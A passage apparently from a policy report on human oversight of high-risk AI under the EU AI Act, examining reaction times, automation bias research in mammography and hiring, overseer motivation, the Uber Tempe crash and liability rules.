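A stricter interpretation of point (d) would require every output to be reversible. Wojdyło argues against this because it would in effect ban systems whose outputs are irreversible, including some in medicine and critical infrastructure. For reversible outputs, Wojdyło would allow the overseer to review only selected decisions afterwards, such as those that people challenge, but recommends periodic checks of other decisions. Those checks are essential in hiring because an applicant ranked 310th seldom knows enough about the ranking to challenge it.

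AESIA is wary of oversight after the fact because effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its insulin example, a doctor must validate or adjust the dose before the patient fills the pump. AESIA also wants an official to validate each proposed grant of social aid, partly because such decisions are not urgent. The EDPS calls the time before an output takes effect the "critical window". It warns that people who review a sample of past decisions may discover harm only after it has occurred, or miss it entirely.

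Some effects of an output may be reversible while others are not. The EDPS mentions suspects whom police arrest after a system identifies them, then release after a human assessment. Their release ends the arrest but does not give them back the hours in custody. Similarly, a recruiter can withdraw a rejection, but the applicant may already have accepted a worse job. A provider who relies on reversibility should be able to explain how long reversal remains possible and what the person will have lost by then.

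Baum and Laux's three modes of oversight leave little room for reversing an individual output after it has taken effect. Their asynchronous overseer changes the system's future behaviour, but Article 14(4)(d) of the Act clearly also covers reversing an individual output, as when a recruiter withdraws a rejection the next morning.

### How fast must the overseer be?

To prevent a harm, the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. The system then needs time to stop. All of this must take less time than the harm:

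detecting + diagnosing + deciding + acting + stopping time < time to harm

The overseer's time to step in starts when the fault first produces a sign that the overseer could notice. It lasts until the harm is done or, if the harm is fully reversible, until nobody can reverse it. If the harm itself is the first sign, even the quickest overseer will be too late.

Suppose a surgical robot's tool starts to drift at 10 millimetres per second towards an artery 6 millimetres away. The surgeon has 0.6 seconds. For a slow case, suppose the ranking finishes at 9 a.m. on Monday and the software will email the rejections at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The recruiter notices at 3 p.m. on Monday that applicants returning from parental leave are missing from the top 50, and finds the cause at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. A manager then has to agree to stop the emails. With illustrative figures for each step, the two cases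 look like this:

| Step | Surgical robot | Rejection emails |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 0.3 seconds | 6 hours |
| Diagnosing | 0.3 seconds | 20 hours |
| Deciding | 0.2 seconds | 4 hours |
| Acting | 0.2 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Stopping time | 0.1 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Total | 1.1 seconds | 31 hours |
| Time to harm | 0.6 seconds | 48 hours |

The surgeon is half a second too late. Even a perfect stop button would limit the injury but could not prevent it. If the robot moved at 4 millimetres per second, the surgeon would have 1.5 seconds and could stop it in time.

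The recruiter has 17 hours to spare only because someone was at work for enough of the 48 hours between the ranking and the emails. If the ranking had finished at 5 p.m. on Friday and the emails had gone out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, the window would have been just as long but might not have included any working hours. An employer should therefore count only the hours when somebody with the power to intervene is on duty. Getting a manager's approval also uses up part of the window, in this case four hours.

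An alarm can help people notice a problem sooner, but whoever responds still has to find out what is happening. The EDPS cautions against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, or that a person can take over immediately when it does. It says interfaces should hand over control early enough for the person to react and engage critically with the task. Long periods of uneventful monitoring can also delay detection, because attention fades.

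### What if nobody can react in time?

When the overseer cannot react fast enough, somebody has to change the system or the way people use it. The provider could slow the robot down, or the surgeon could mark a boundary around the artery before the operation so that the tool stops there without anyone pressing a button. Marking the boundary is anticipatory oversight if the surgeon can adjust it for each patient and learn from earlier operations.

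AI agents create a different problem because they take many small steps whose effects may add up. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. If the leader approved every step, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. If she only looked for patterns afterwards, she might find a harm too late to prevent it.

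Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write an agenda in advance, with rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person compares the agent's log with the agenda and revises the agenda. A recruiter might tell an agent that searches for candidates to hand over any case where someone mentions illness or parental leave. The recruiter would later check which of these cases the agent handed over and which it missed.

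The agenda determines when the agent must call on a person, so it is meant to complement intervention during operation. Such intervention seems necessary under point (d) of Article 14(4), because a general rule written in advance cannot amount to a decision about every particular situation that comes up later. The agenda also protects only against problems that somebody foresaw.

Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14, but it requires that people can express their reasons in the agenda, compare the agent's conduct with it, and change it so that the agent behaves differently. Judging by the record of existing agents, they think these conditions are not yet met in any substantial sense. They argue that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents cannot be overseen effectively without meeting these conditions. They also acknowledge that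 agendas and inspections could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. It is also unclear whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" that turns an employer from a deployer into a provider.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that agents may need retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. For irreversible actions, it calls for confirmation before high-impact steps, a way to undo actions where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. To avoid a bottleneck, the software should identify which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and continue with the rest. A recruitment agent could then keep arranging interviews while a rejection awaits the recruiter's approval.

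According to the contents list published by DIN, the draft European standard on human oversight has clauses on "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The public enquiry on the draft ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Providers who follow the draft gain no presumption of conformity from it until the Official Journal cites a final version.

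### What can an overseer do in 72 seconds?

An overseer who can review one case in time may not be able to keep up with a full day's cases. A recruiter with 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, or 54 if breaks and other tasks take two hours.

How much time an overseer needs depends on the judgment involved. In the EDPS's example, deciding whether a picture shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows a person driving. A recruiter can check the dates of a career gap within 72 seconds, but may need much longer to find out what the applicant did during the gap and decide whether it should count against her.

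If a proper review takes five minutes, one recruiter can complete 96 in eight hours, which leaves 304 applications unreviewed. If the recruiter is a gate, those applications wait, and after five days the backlog is 1,520 applications, or almost 16 days of work. The backlog at least makes the shortage of time visible, although the employer may respond by asking for faster approvals. If the recruiter is a switch, the outputs take effect without review. Shortlists keep arriving on time, so the employer may not notice the shortage.

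AESIA's preference for validating every action gives the recruiter an opportunity to step in on every application, but with 400 a day, the recruiter has hardly any time to use it. Wojdyło accepts that some systems may have to become less efficient for oversight to be real. For this employer, that would mean hiring more recruiters, processing fewer applications or reviewing some less thoroughly.

The recruiter could spend 30 seconds on every application, which would take three hours and 20 minutes, and use the remaining time for 56 full reviews. This works only if the recruiter picks the right 56 after the quick look. In 30 seconds, the recruiter can easily spot a three-year gap but can also easily miss a paragraph about bookkeeping at the end of a CV.

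Delaying the harm may be easier than getting the recruiter to spot the problem sooner. Suppose the employer holds every rejection for two weeks and makes no job offers in the meantime. The recruiter reads a random sample of 40 applications a day and notices after a week that the ranking penalises parental leave. If the software firm fixes the penalty within three days, the system can rescore all of that week's applicants before anyone receives a rejection. At 20 wrongly ranked applicants a day, up to 100 people could benefit. If the rejections had gone out every night and the jobs had been filled, the same discovery would have helped only later applicants. The drawback is that everyone waits longer for an answer.

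## Do overseers catch AI errors?

Holding every rejection for two weeks helps applicants only if the recruiter notices in that time that the ranking is wrong. In experiments, people often miss AI errors, and they also reject many correct outputs. Article 14(4)(b) covers only over-reliance on AI output, known as automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A recruiter makes an error of commission by leaving the returning mother off the shortlist because the software ranked her 310th. If the software also flags CVs that may contain false claims, a recruiter makes an error of omission by overlooking an impossible claim because the software didn't flag it.

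### Why do people rely on a system that is usually right?

Relying on the system is often reasonable. Suppose the ranking is right about 380 of the day's 400 applications. A recruiter who checks them all will find nothing wrong with 95% of them, and will be tempted to check less. But the employer appointed the recruiter to find the 20 errors, and a recruiter who accepts everything will miss them all.

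According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may also overlook signs of an error or assume that the system knows better, and a preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites earlier work in which people tended to go along with automation when they trusted it more than their own judgment. A new recruiter may therefore be more at risk of automation bias than an experienced one.

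The same paper describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. A recruiter with 72 seconds per application can't read every CV properly, but one with five minutes might still defer to the score.

People follow advice too readily from other people as well as from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

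### Why does attention fade?

The more accurate a system is, the less practice its overseer gets at finding errors and the less reason they have to expect any. If the ranking's 20 errors are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, one comes up every 24 minutes. If the software firm cuts them to two a day, one comes up every four hours. The recruiter also gets no signal after missing an error, because the applicant doesn't appear on the shortlist.

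*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and for situations that demand deep familiarity with the work, which is when their oversight is most needed.

A recruiter whose mind wanders may know all about the penalty for career gaps and have a working override, so the condition they fail, of the four, is self-control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists understand automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. The causes they list include tiredness, workload, task complexity and screen design. An employer could respond with breaks, smaller batches or a change of task every hour, none of which Article 14(4)(b) mentions.

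### What happens when radiologists get wrong advice?

Much of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers can use images whose correct answers they already know. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

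| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that the experiment had no readings without AI, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of the former with the harm of the latter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 health professionals, that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

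Errors of omission are harder to study because the AI gives the overseer nothing to disagree with. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

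On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (between five and six). With AI, the readers also looked around these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

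On the 14 false alarms, however, the readers did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% of these healthy cases, up from 21% without it. This increase and the drop in sensitivity both mean that readers reported fewer suspected cancers in the second round. Every reader did the round without AI first, so some of the drop in sensitivity may reflect a general reluctance to recall women. The difference in eye movements is too small to rule this out.

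The experiment also cannot show how often this happens in an ordinary clinic. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in normal use, and the readers had little experience with it. Radiologists who have seen an AI system perform well for years might trust it more than these readers did.

Taib and colleagues suggest that AI companies should prioritize missing fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But even with AI, the readers wrongly recalled most of the healthy women in the false-alarm cases. Taib and colleagues also want companies to avoid adding prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 with four or more, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. The two aims conflict if a company simply makes its system more sensitive.

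Prompts can also help direct attention to the right places. In a separate eye-tracking study described by the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions.

An AI system can improve people's overall accuracy even if it misleads them when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and could change their answers after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If those figures held at any error rate, the AI would have to be wrong in about 74% of cases, or 58% for students, before its feedback lowered overall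 accuracy. An employer that looks only at overall accuracy could therefore miss that its staff are bad at catching the system's mistakes.

### What did the Swedish screening trial measure?

The largest trial in this field shows a clear benefit from AI, but it did not test whether radiologists catch the AI's errors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 Swedish women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

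Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Doctors later diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that may be due to chance. The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by about 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

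These figures measure the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so they don't show how often radiologists found cancers that the AI had missed. For example, two clinics could each screen 100 women with cancer and detect 80 cases, giving both a sensitivity of 80%. In the first, the AI flags 90 cancers, and the radiologists confirm 80 of them but find none of the ten it missed. In the second, the AI flags 72, and the radiologists confirm them all and find eight of the 28 it missed.

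In the Swedish trial, the AI's risk score also determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. A mammogram showing cancer could therefore get one reader instead of two if the AI wrongly scored it as low risk. The results were good despite this risk, which is a strong argument for using such a system. An authority applying Article 14 would still need separate evidence of what the radiologists do when the AI is wrong.

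### Do recruiters resist a discriminatory AI?

The experiment closest to the recruiter's work comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design.

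First, 528 people acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

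One group of professionals decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. A third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which used neither.

Without AI, the professionals on average favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the generic AI. They followed the two systems equally often, so human oversight did not filter out the discriminatory advice. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences continued to affect their choices whichever system they used.

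Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias. Even a weak influence can matter if it always favours the same group. If people followed the AI 55% of the time across 1,000 pairs in which it rated a man above a woman, they would choose 550 men and 450 women.

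The experiment greatly simplified hiring, since real recruiters can read a CV or talk to an applicant. It also rewarded performance but not fairness. For hiring, the generic AI predicted applicants' results with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair one, so participants had a financial reason to follow the generic AI. Real recruiters often have a similar incentive. The result is therefore better evidence of whether people resist discrimination that seems profitable than of whether they can detect it.

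### What if overseers reject correct outputs?

People may reject good advice from an AI system because they overestimate their own ability, remember the system's past mistakes, cannot interpret its output or feel uncomfortable with automation, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms can also lead people to stop using a system.

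*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, much more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice (automation bias), but no more likely to follow correct advice. The study counted every failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, so the 45% may include people who simply trusted their own view of the case.

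When a system is usually right, even mild distrust can add more errors than it removes. If the recruiter corrects 15 of the software's 20 errors but also overrides one in ten of its 380 correct decisions, 43 of the day's 400 decisions will be wrong instead of 20. Training that makes recruiters suspicious of every decision could therefore leave applicants worse off.

### Why does Article 14 name only one bias?

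Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act does not name any others, such as confirmation bias or algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain this choice. The reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's April 2021 draft. In an opinion, Parliament warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment and referred to experiments, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

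One possible reason, they suggest, is that lawmakers were willing to tolerate human errors that did not shift decisions to machines. A recruiter who wrongly rejects a good recommendation is at least still making the decision. But tolerating such errors would give the software firm an incentive to make recruiters too sceptical, for instance by displaying doubts about every score. The recruiters' mistaken overrides would then harm the employer and the applicants.

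The word "remain" suggests that a warning on the recruiter's first day is not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as simple notification. They argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the provider has to assess whether its measures actually make overseers aware of the bias. They would also read the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. That reading fits the purpose of Article 14, but the software firm could reply that point (b) mentions only awareness, and only "as appropriate and proportionate".

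Automation bias can also affect whether a system is high-risk. One exemption in Article 6(3) covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them. If a provider wrongly decides that its system is exempt, it will not apply the safeguard against over-reliance in Article 14(4)(b).

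### Who has to prevent it?

The Act places the explicit duty on the provider, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. A provider of recruitment software controls the screen and the instructions, but not how tired the recruiter is, how many applications the employer assigns or whether a manager complains about late shortlists.

Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that its requirements of "competence, training and authority" and "necessary support" include making overseers aware of the bias, as far as the employer controls the causes. If a court agreed, an employer could not rely only on the warning in the software firm's manual. It is less clear whether the employer would also have to reduce overseers' workload, which may lower the risk of bias without making them more aware of it.

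Harmonised standards could fill some of the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction, including research on other biases, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. One option is a checklist of causes of bias and remedies that psychologists have verified. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too costly to prescribe for all high-risk systems.

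### Why is automation bias hard to prove?

A provider that breaches Article 14(4)(b) could face a substantial fine, but an authority would first have to establish what went wrong. If a recruiter left a mother returning to work off a shortlist, the recruiter may have deferred to the AI system's score, or may have read her CV and agreed with the score. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision is rarely enough to show which happened. Researchers usually establish a bias by studying many decisions in experiments, and recreating a workplace for a court case would probably cost too much.

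They see expert testimony as the only workable method for now. An expert could examine what the provider told the overseers and check the system's logs to see how quickly the overseers worked. For example, a log showing that the recruiter approved 200 applications at four seconds each would be strong evidence of inattention, even if it could not show the reason for any single decision.

An authority also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier cite other researchers' example of a provider that treats a selection as potentially unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU equality law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. Without an agreed correct answer,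 an authority will struggle to show that the overseer accepted a wrong one because of automation bias.

### Does awareness reduce the bias?

In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers warned participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. Participants followed the two systems equally often. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

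In the Pakistani trial, doctors trained in AI did worse when given flawed advice, which supports the same conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that their course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They were also free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

These results show that awareness is not enough. A recruiter who knows that people over-rely on AI still doesn't know which of today's 400 rankings is wrong. The results don't prove that awareness is useless, since neither the Pakistani trial nor the Joint Research Centre experiment tested the same advice on people without the training or the warning.

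Changes to the task have better support, though they don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research on "cognitive forcing", which interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In one-off decisions, it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three such measures failed among 373 people assessing how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent, particularly among those less inclined to effortful thinking.

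Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions (RSNA). The mammography experiment did not test any of these measures. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. For the ranking system, the software firm could go beyond a general warning about automation bias and tell the recruiter to open the CV whenever a career gap has lowered the score.

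An employer can also test the system for changes instead of relying on the recruiter to notice every one. In an editorial on the British study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. The employer could keep a set of old applications that experienced staff have assessed, and run them through the ranking system after every update.

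## Does the overseer's motivation matter, and who takes the blame?

A recruiter may open the returning mother's CV, find her bookkeeping work, know how to move her up, and still leave her in 310th place because the shift is nearly over. More training or a better screen would not help, since the recruiter already knows what is wrong. They lack only fitting intentions, the last of the four conditions for effective oversight.

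### Why count motives at all?

Sterz and colleagues argue that reducing a risk takes effort, and that an able overseer who does not care will make none. An overseer with bad aims is worse than an idle one, because power and knowledge make it easier to do harm. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. Without the power to override the system, this person could do much less damage.

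Low motivation can also undermine the other conditions. A recruiter who does not care whether the shortlist is fair will probably stop opening CVs sooner, and so know less about each case. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several OpenAI contractors hired to grade the answers of the company's models lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the work. McClune connects this with the volume of work, so workload may have mattered as much as attitude.

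### Can a regulator judge motives?

The AI Act regulates conduct, for good reasons. An inspector can check how many CVs a recruiter opened and how long each approval took, but can't see whether the recruiter cared. Indifference, exhaustion and an order to hurry can all produce the same four-second approval. A legal duty to have the right attitude would also give employers a reason to question staff about their beliefs. It would often add little, because indirect discrimination can be unlawful regardless of intent.

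These objections are weaker against intentions than against motives. An intention is what the recruiter is trying to do, and a motive is why. The 2024 definition requires fitting intentions, not good motives. A recruiter who checks career gaps only to keep their job has a selfish motive but a fitting intention.

An employer cannot order anyone to care about fairness, but it can give people reasons to try. An inspector can examine many of those reasons, because pay schemes, targets and workloads are usually documented.

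### Can job design and pay replace good motives?

Sterz and colleagues expect better-designed jobs to support fitting intentions. They draw on a model from work psychology that names five features of motivating jobs: varied skills, a recognisable piece of work, a sense that the task matters, autonomy and feedback. A recruiter who clicks through 400 rankings and never hears what happened to any of the applicants gets little of this. The employer could let recruiters follow some applications through to the interview and tell them which of the candidates they restored got the job.

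Pay is harder to get right. If the employer paid €5 for each override, the recruiter could earn €2,000 a day by overriding all 400 rankings, whether or not they were correct. A bonus for speed would reward accepting them all unread. A fixed wage for the hours spent on oversight avoids both problems, but it does not reward extra care.

### When the overseer also has to fill the post

Suppose a recruiter earns €300 for each post filled within 30 days. On day 27, the recruiter notices that the system has ranked six mothers returning to work near the bottom, although they look suitable. Reading their applications properly and arranging interviews would take a week, so the recruiter would miss the deadline and lose the €300. The recruiter may have nothing against mothers and still decide to leave the ranking alone, and a course on automation bias would not remove the financial incentive to do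 so.

Baum and Laux accept that one person may both decide and oversee. Taking part in the decisions keeps that person engaged and familiar with the work but makes it harder to stand back from it.

Separating the roles completely also has drawbacks. An outsider who only monitors the ranking gets less practice at hiring and may find it harder to stay alert. A small employer may have nobody else to appoint. When one person must do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend outside review and independent benchmarks, but accept that neither removes the tension.

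A compliance officer who gains nothing from filling posts could review the rankings and overrides every month. The officer will usually be too late to help a particular applicant, but could notice that the recruiter restores fewer applicants as the 30-day deadline approaches.

A benchmark may help a recruiter who has fallen into the habit of agreeing with the ranking, but it helps less if the recruiter has seen the problem and wants the bonus. In that case, the employer could stop paying the bonus on posts where the recruiter also oversees the ranking.

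### What is a moral crumple zone?

If the employer leaves the conflict in place and a newspaper later reports that the ranking penalised mothers, the recruiter may be blamed because their name is on the approvals. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

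Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but the reactor was losing cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that set off the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

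Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault, and that the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

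On that account, a recruiter may be less exposed to blame than a surgeon or a driver, because a biased ranking causes harm slowly and without a dramatic event. But the recruiter loses that protection if the log shows that they saw the pattern and kept approving shortlists.

Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, particularly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability. But she thinks public perceptions can influence official reports and later the law.

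### The crash in Tempe

One of Elish's cases did end in a criminal court. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

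The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her previous positions with each switch. It therefore could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking and relied on the driver to step in.

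Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Vasquez had a working brake and a clear view, so she had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. She had a phone playing throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

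The investigators also found that Uber had made this failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from its test cars. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had banned phone use without making drivers sign the policy individually. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation for failures.

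After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. None of these measures requires better-motivated drivers, which suggests that job design and supervision can do much to keep overseers attentive.

### Who paid for it?

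In March 2019, the prosecutor Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving detailed reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to BusinessLIVE (2023).

The case ended on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had one job, to watch the road. Her lawyers argued that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car.

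The 2024 account of moral responsibility allows for shared responsibility, so both sides could be right. Vasquez could have watched the road, and Uber's managers could have kept the second employee and checked the recordings. Elish's concept fits the legal outcome better than it fits the crash itself, because only the driver faced criminal charges for a failure the company had contributed to.

### Does naming an overseer create the same risk?

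Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to particular people, which also identifies whom to blame. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, call these overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the workplace, and the Act does not expressly require the employer to organise the work around those measures. A recruiter assigned to oversight may be accountable for tasks without anyone having checked that a person can do them.

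Corrêa and colleagues argue that the employer's freedom to organise its staff under Article 26(3) also obliges it to specify and test these tasks before assigning them. Article 26(3) mentions only the freedom, but their reading fits the aim of effective oversight. An employer that followed it would learn from testing, before any scandal, that 72 seconds per application is too little.

Naming the recruiter does not transfer any of the employer's legal duties under the Act. If the recruiter lacked training or authority, the employer breached Article 26, no matter how many shortlists the recruiter approved. In practice, though, the employer writes the job description, holds the logs and conducts the internal inquiry, so it is well placed to attribute a failure to the recruiter's carelessness.

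A written assignment would make that harder. It could state how many applications the recruiter can reasonably check in a day, which decisions they may change and whom to tell when the workload exceeds the limit. If the recruiter reported 400 applications a day against a limit of 96 and nothing changed, the record would suggest that the manager who received the report was responsible.

### Who is liable under the law?

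Authorities can fine the software firm if it breaches Article 14 and the employer if it breaches Article 26. For either breach, the maximum under Article 99 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. The Act sets no fine for the recruiter as an employee. The fines go into public funds, so an applicant who wants compensation has to claim it under another law.

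The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* judged that such rules could strongly favour claimants. But the Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree, and withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records.

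The returning mother therefore has to rely mainly on existing law. To prove careless oversight, she would need to know her score and how long the recruiter looked at her application, but the employer holds that information. Equality law offers her a better route, because if she can establish facts that suggest sex discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove there was none.

The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes that it now covers software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless.

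The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone. A patient injured by a defective insulin pump could claim under it, but an applicant left off a shortlist because of a defective ranking could not.

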